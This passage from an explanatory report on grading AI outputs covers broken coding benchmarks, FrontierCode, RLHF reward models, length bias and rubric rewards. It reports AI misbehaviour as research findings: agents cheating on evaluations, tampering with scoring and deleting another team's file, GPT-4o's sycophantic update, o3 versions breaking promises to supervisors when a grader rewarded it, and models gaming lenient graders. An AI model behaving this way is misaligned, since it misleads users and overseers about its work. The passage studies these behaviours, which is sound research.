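OpenAI was more critical, announcing in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. It recommended a more difficult benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of these tasks, AI agents investigated each task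 and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 as broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each task, which identified 249. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

Some of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI says these faults arose because the programmers who wrote the original tests wanted to check one specific change, and had no reason to allow for every other correct way of making it.

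The high scores look odd given the audit. A model that scores 80.3 percent fails about 144 tasks, so even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the first method found. Tests that check too little can explain only about 30 of those passes, so the model must have passed some tasks by supplying details that nobody had asked for. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or seen the original fix in training.

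Such faults also matter more as models improve. When models fail three-quarters of a benchmark's tasks, most of the failures are the models' own mistakes, but once they fail only a fifth, broken tasks may cause a large share of the remaining failures. Further progress on the benchmark may then consist of learning to satisfy unreasonable tests. If used in training, the same tests would reward a model for guessing arbitrary details and penalise it for correct work.

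### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, is meant to grade changes by the standard that METR's maintainers applied, without needing a maintainer to read every attempt. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution. Each task took more than 40 hours, so the full set took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. Nearly all of the human judgement goes into writing the criteria, which computers can then apply to any number of attempts.

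Ordinary tests check whether the change works, and other commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. If the model has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. The model may change only a limited number of lines, and only in certain files. For open-ended tasks, an AI model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in a particular solution, so that the solution doesn't fail for superficial reasons. An AI model also reads the change and grades its style and design against written instructions.

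Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A change that misses even one blocker scores 0, however well it does on the other criteria. If the blockers on a task are worth 60 points out of 100, a change that clears them all and earns half of the remaining 40 points scores 80. Sadler worried that polish could make up for failing to do the task, and this rule prevents that. It shares a drawback with his minimum mark, because one badly chosen blocker can give excellent work a score of 0.

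One task was to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The output was the same, but the change failed a blocker. If somebody later modified the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. An experienced maintainer notices this fault at once, though a test of the program's current behavior can't detect it. But another maintainer might have merged the change and mentioned the problem in a comment. METR's 68 percent suggests that such disagreements are common, and each FrontierCode task reflects the standards of the people who wrote it.

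The people who wrote FrontierCode's grading criteria also had to test them, by writing deliberately lazy or wrong solutions to see whether the grader would accept them and valid but unusual ones to see whether it would reject them. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode gives 81 percent fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, though this is the company's own estimate.

Version 2.0 came out in October 2026 with stricter requirements and tasks from more projects, including security fixes and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The table gives the scores that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists for both versions.

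| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. At least 49.1 percent of the model's changes must have cleared every blocker, because a change that clears them all can still lose points on the other criteria.

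The six models scored within 8 points of one another on the older version and are almost 22 points apart on the newer one. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell the furthest, from third place to last, which is some reassurance that the company did not design the newer version to favour its product. SWE-2 may have fallen because it is worse than the other models at large tasks. Cognition may also have fitted it to the older version without training on that version's tasks, for instance by keeping whichever training methods raised the score.

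### Satisfying the check without doing the task

The changes that METR's maintainers refused were mostly honest attempts that fell short. A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the check, which is called reward hacking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in all of the institute's tests of model capabilities. NIST, the American standards agency, has documented agents that solved SWE-bench Verified tasks using information they were not supposed to have.

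Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that keeping some tests hidden from the model detected hardly any more cheating on programming problems. Asking another AI model to judge the solution worked very well when the cheating was unambiguous. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

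Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates for 20 models on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios involve ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counted as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rate therefore covers more than passing tests dishonestly, and some of what it counts looks more like recklessness than fraud.

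| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models in the comparison with publicly downloadable weights had rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. Small differences in the table mean little. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But chance can't explain the difference between 4 and 50 percent.

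Training probably explains much of the cheating. NIST notes that developers who use reinforcement learning must design the training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models and found reward hacking rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. Its comparison of two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the one with more reinforcement learning cheated substantially more often on the same tasks.

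The amount of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic use a great deal of it and their newest models cheat least. They may have removed more of the loopholes from their training tasks, or penalised cheating when they caught it. Rates can also change quickly within one company. Anthropic's fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models have rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash belongs to a cheaper line of models. These drops suggest that training on automatic scores doesn't have to produce high rates of cheating.

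How often an agent cheats depends on its situation as well as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. In settings where agents rarely cheated alone, 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent with a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios might therefore cheat much more often in a team whose members can read one another's submissions.

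## Chatbot answers: rewards learned from human preferences

No test suite can check a chatbot's answer to someone who asks how to turn down a wedding invitation. Hardly anyone could say in advance what a good answer must contain, but most people can say which of two answers they would rather have received. Developers use this ability to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts the raters' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' choices amount to a definition of quality, though nobody has to write one.

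In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short clips of an AI agent's behaviour instead of writing a reward function for it. Researchers then applied the method to summaries and to long answers to questions. In 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

### From choices to a score

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number. Training adjusts it to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives the loss for one comparison as

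loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the answer the rater preferred, *y*⁻ the other answer and *r* the reward model's score. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that places essays on a scale.

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, it assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the model more. Unlike an examiner's scale, which covers only the essays that judges compared, a reward model can score answers that no person has read. This makes it practical to use in training, but it also means many of its scores are extrapolations.

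Those extrapolations are riskiest for answers unlike any that the raters compared, so developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting away from the model it started as. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the quantity that training raises as

*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To calculate the divergence, take an answer the trained model gives, find how many times likelier it is than under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average over the trained model's answers. If the starting model chose equally among four answers and the trained model always gives the first, that answer has become four times likelier and the divergence is log 4, or 1.39. With the λ of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues normally used, this costs the chatbot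 about 0.06 points of reward. It will change its answers only where the reward model's score rises by more than the penalty.

### How far to push the score

A chatbot's answers can get worse when its score is pushed too high, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of its choices. They could then push answers towards higher scores from these smaller "proxy" models and check at every stage how the gold model scored them.

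They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* selection, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. No training takes place, but a larger *n* means stronger selection, and the divergence from the chatbot's ordinary behaviour is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score of the chosen answers follows the curve

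*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy and the score starts at zero for *n* = 1. Near the start, β*d* is small and the gold score rises by about α for each unit of *d*. The loss grows with the square of *d*, so it eventually overtakes the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2.

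| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 16 answers gives 90 percent of the best possible gain, while choosing among 60,000 does about as well as choosing among 4. The proxy's score rises with every row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would pick the last row.

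Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

Noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above average on the gold score. Half of the proxy's gain is noise, but selecting for higher proxy scores still raises the average gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer is better. It may give ever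 higher scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, well past the point where extra length helps.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so developers could have got the same result by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

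The biggest limitation is the gold model itself. Gao and colleagues' curves use it to measure how far a proxy departs from the rater, but they don't measure how far real raters' judgments depart from what people want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough for raters to prefer it.

### Later tests of the curve

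Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found over-optimisation in these methods too. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to judge the answers, and Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well.

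Other work has qualified the original result. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula for the divergence under best-of-*n* is an upper bound. If a chatbot has only two equally likely answers to a question, for example, selection cannot raise the divergence above log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. The true reward also does not have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that selection favours. A proxy that scores every answer 3 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

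Gao and colleagues could not find a tidy rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. With *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K*, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

More divergence helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose well among more unusual answers. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, which is also why searching a larger crowd for its tallest member adds little height. The tallest of 100 random people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the tallest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

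The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By the formula, that 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The formula fitted the measured peaks closely and far better than a straight line did, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the formula holds for human raters, which nobody has yet tested, buying more comparisons of the same kind is an expensive way to improve a chatbot.

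Fresh comparisons may help more, because raters can judge the unusual answers the chatbot has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting the reward model *k* times over the same total distance adds a gain proportional to log *k*, so going from two rounds to four adds the same gain as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later work by Wolf and colleagues, in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the last.

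### Length as volume

The analyst paid by the report raised the count by writing more reports. A chatbot gives one answer per question, so the nearest equivalent is writing longer answers. Raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and reward models trained on their preferences learn the same association. Researchers have plotted scores against length for thousands of answers and found a strong correlation, for example in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023).

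Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained chatbots on three sets of comparisons and sorted the answers into narrow bands by number of tokens (words or parts of words). Within each band, they compared scores from before and after training. If training had improved the content, scores should have risen even among answers of similar length.

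| Source of the comparisons | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions, human choices | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Conversations, AI-generated preferences | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |
| Technical questions, readers' upvotes | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |

The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15 percent. The technical answers were already near the maximum length, so the chatbot could gain less by lengthening them.

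Singhal and colleagues also trained a chatbot without the reward model, rewarding only length, up to a target. On the first set of questions, AI judges standing in for people preferred its answers to the original chatbot's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. On the other two sets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the reward model.

A preference for long answers among the judges may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, the picked answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The chatbot trained on length won 56 percent with answers that averaged 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the chatbot had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Length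 therefore has some value as a proxy for quality, even though it is a poor definition of it.

The reward models caused most of the problem. The standard model for the first set of questions correctly predicted 61.5 percent of the human choices that were not in its training data. After the researchers balanced the training data so that length gave answers no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. This suggests that the standard model had learned little about those answers beyond their length.

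### Correcting for length

Singhal and colleagues tried penalizing long answers during training. Training failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, the average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the AI judges preferred answers from the chatbot trained without the penalty 56 percent of the time.

Later corrections are more refined. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, which isn't linear. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also deals with paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, which reward models can favour. Many chatbot evaluations now adjust for length. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

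Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, toward short answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a wordier correct one of about 477. A fair grader should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, preferred it more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

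Fein and colleagues narrowed these gaps by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to wordiness and removing it. The same method worked for a bias against answers that admit uncertainty, but it did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), probably because no single direction corresponds to sycophancy.

Even a correction that works can create a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a reward that lost 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. With the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the share of open-ended trivia questions the chatbot answered correctly fell from 56 to 41 percent, while its average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training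 without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty was responsible. Hedges make answers longer, and reward models tend to give them lower scores anyway. The experiment used one reward model and a chatbot with only 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in leading systems.

Developers can easily miss such a shift. They usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but a chatbot trained with that model will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed collection can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select among its answers, and then measuring length and other traits, such as confidence and sycophancy, in the results.

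None of the 30 published corrections surveyed reports enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind. Twelve report better answers after training or selection, and five made answers worse in at least one setting. Developers can clearly control length now, but they have much less evidence that doing so makes answers better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

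OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

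An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 5.8 to 4.8. At 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6 to 5.5. The preference flips when the primary signal's weight drops below 60 percent, even though the scores from both signals stay the same.

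OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. No evaluation measured sycophancy specifically, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had just added the same ratings to the reward, so the new model would naturally do well on them.

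Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good figures and released it. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

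The testers had the kind of tacit knowledge that Sadler describes in experienced teachers. OpenAI's account supports taking such verdicts seriously, but the company doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers usually feel uneasy about such updates, blocking every release that worries them would hold back many good ones. OpenAI also hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or publicly tested how much each change contributed, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

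OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. It also committed to using qualitative judgement to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### Models that side with their grader

In all these cases the chatbot learned habits that happened to score well, and it could have done so without representing the grader at all. A more capable model might instead learn what its grader rewards and optimize for that directly. Such a model would be hard to detect, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it would behave just like a model optimizing for what they want.

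*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader favoured one way of writing code and that users favoured another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy tends to write code the way its documents say the grader favours, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a capable model might recognise the test.

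The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

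They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was strong on some kinds of task and uncertain on others.

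A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

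| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it had learned about the grader. The right-hand column alone would suggest that training had made the model more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

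Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Another group, Redwood Research, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by altering the tests. One model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points with this training and 33 without it. The other's was 15 points with it and 2 without. The invented documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to alter them.

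The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and the versions tested are not the model OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. If a model showed no effect, it would be hard to tell whether it was unaffected by its grader or had not learned the documents' content. A more advanced model might also detect that someone had planted the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained on human preferences may be most sensitive to its grader in ordinary conversation, but they mostly used short, simple programming tasks.

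## Medical and scientific answers: written rubrics as rewards

Someone who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets needs an answer that is accurate, clear and complete enough to act on. No automatic test can check all of that. A reward model fitted to people's preferences can score the answer, but it doesn't explain the score and may reward little besides length. Since 2025 many developers have used rubrics instead. For each question, a person or an AI model writes a list of criteria, and an AI grader decides whether an answer meets each one.

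The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 as a test for finished models. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and roughly 48,000 criteria that doctors wrote for them. A response gains points for meeting some criteria, such as advising the person to see a health professional for an evaluation, and loses points for meeting others, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal.

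Most criteria in these medical and scientific rubrics require the grader to check only whether something is present, whereas essay rubrics usually require the marker to judge how good the structure or style is. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria "atomic" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI grader can decide whether an answer recommends seeing a professional more consistently than whether the answer is good. Developers can also see which criteria earned the reward. Later experiments have not supported Jayalath and colleagues' expectation that an answer could meet a criterion whatever its length or formatting.

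### From criteria to a reward

The usual reward adds up the weights of the good criteria that an answer meets and the bad ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight:

reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has three good criteria. An answer earns 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for suggesting that the person ask a pharmacist about other painkillers, and 2 for mentioning stomach bleeding. A short, sound answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 8 out of 10 points, or 0.8. A long answer that meets all three criteria gets 1.0, even if it also wrongly says that taking ibuprofen with food keeps it from raising blood pressure.

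Adding a bad criterion, "contains misleading medical advice", with a weight of 4 reverses the order. The sound answer avoids it and scores 12/14, or 0.86, while the misleading one scores 10/14, or 0.71. Any weight above 2 would have been enough, because the misleading answer's advantage was the 2 points for stomach bleeding. But with a weight of 4, the misleading answer still scores higher on average if the grader misses the false claim more than half the time.

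HealthBench uses a slightly different rule, which subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive points alone. The two answers would score 0.8 and 0.6 under this rule. The choice between the rules makes little difference in training. The experiments described here all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, which removes the difference between the two rules.

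### Evidence that rubrics help

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, were among the first to train a model this way. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), they took about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones, each with a reference answer, and had an AI model turn each answer into a rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending the safe partial dose in the reference answer, and 4 for explaining why a full correction would be risky.

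They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one experiment they compared several sources of feedback, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
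| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the grader read the rubric and gave the answer a single overall rating instead of adding up weights. In the main experiments this worked better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues found could be brittle. Sadler, who wanted markers to judge an essay as a whole and then consult criteria, might have predicted this. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

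HealthBench somewhat favors rubric training because it scores answers with rubrics too. In the main medical experiment, the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, also graded both the training and the test. Rubric training raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 percent relative to training on the grader's plain ratings. The gain was 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. This smaller gain is better evidence that rubric training improved what the model could do, because a model can't raise its GPQA-Diamond score by pleasing a grader.

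### A grader that gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for two faults in this kind of training: a grader that misapplies the rubric, and a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific ones, with answers graded against AI-written rubrics.

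To study the grader, the researchers ran the training once with a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, checked the results. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, and in most of its errors it gave credit where the panel gave none. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92 percent in both fields but cost more to run.

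Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions in each field. They identified the criteria that the training grader credited in that test but not in the previous one, and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Field and grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
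| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% | no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% | no upward trend |

Most of the new credit that the weak grader gave late in training was therefore unearned. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so the problem was not limited to very small models.

The rising share of false credits does not by itself prove that the model was exploiting the grader more. Suppose a model gains 100 new credits early in training, 39 of them false, and later gains only 60, again with 39 false. The share rises from 39 to 65 percent only because the model made fewer real gains. Other results show that quality did stop improving while the weak grader's scores kept rising. The panel's score for the medical model peaked around step 250 and then slipped. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench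 score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader it reached 0.316. Training with the weak grader still improved the model on this test overall, but the second half of the training lowered its score.

The false credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the grader gave full credit for part of a requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three. In the second, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the third, it accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the specific point required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

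The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and scientific experts on answers from other models, using a scale on which 100 means full agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader about 75. The strong grader therefore matched the experts as well as the panel used to check it did. The weak grader was only about five points worse, which might look acceptable on a fixed set of answers. Training turned that small difference into a large one because it kept reinforcing the answers on which the weak grader was wrong.

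### Knowing when to stop

A developer could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but the training grader's score never showed where the peak was, and asking three leading models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to a question. They then calculate how likely the model would be to write each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

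gap = average of [log P(answer, given the question) − log P(answer, given the question and rubric)].

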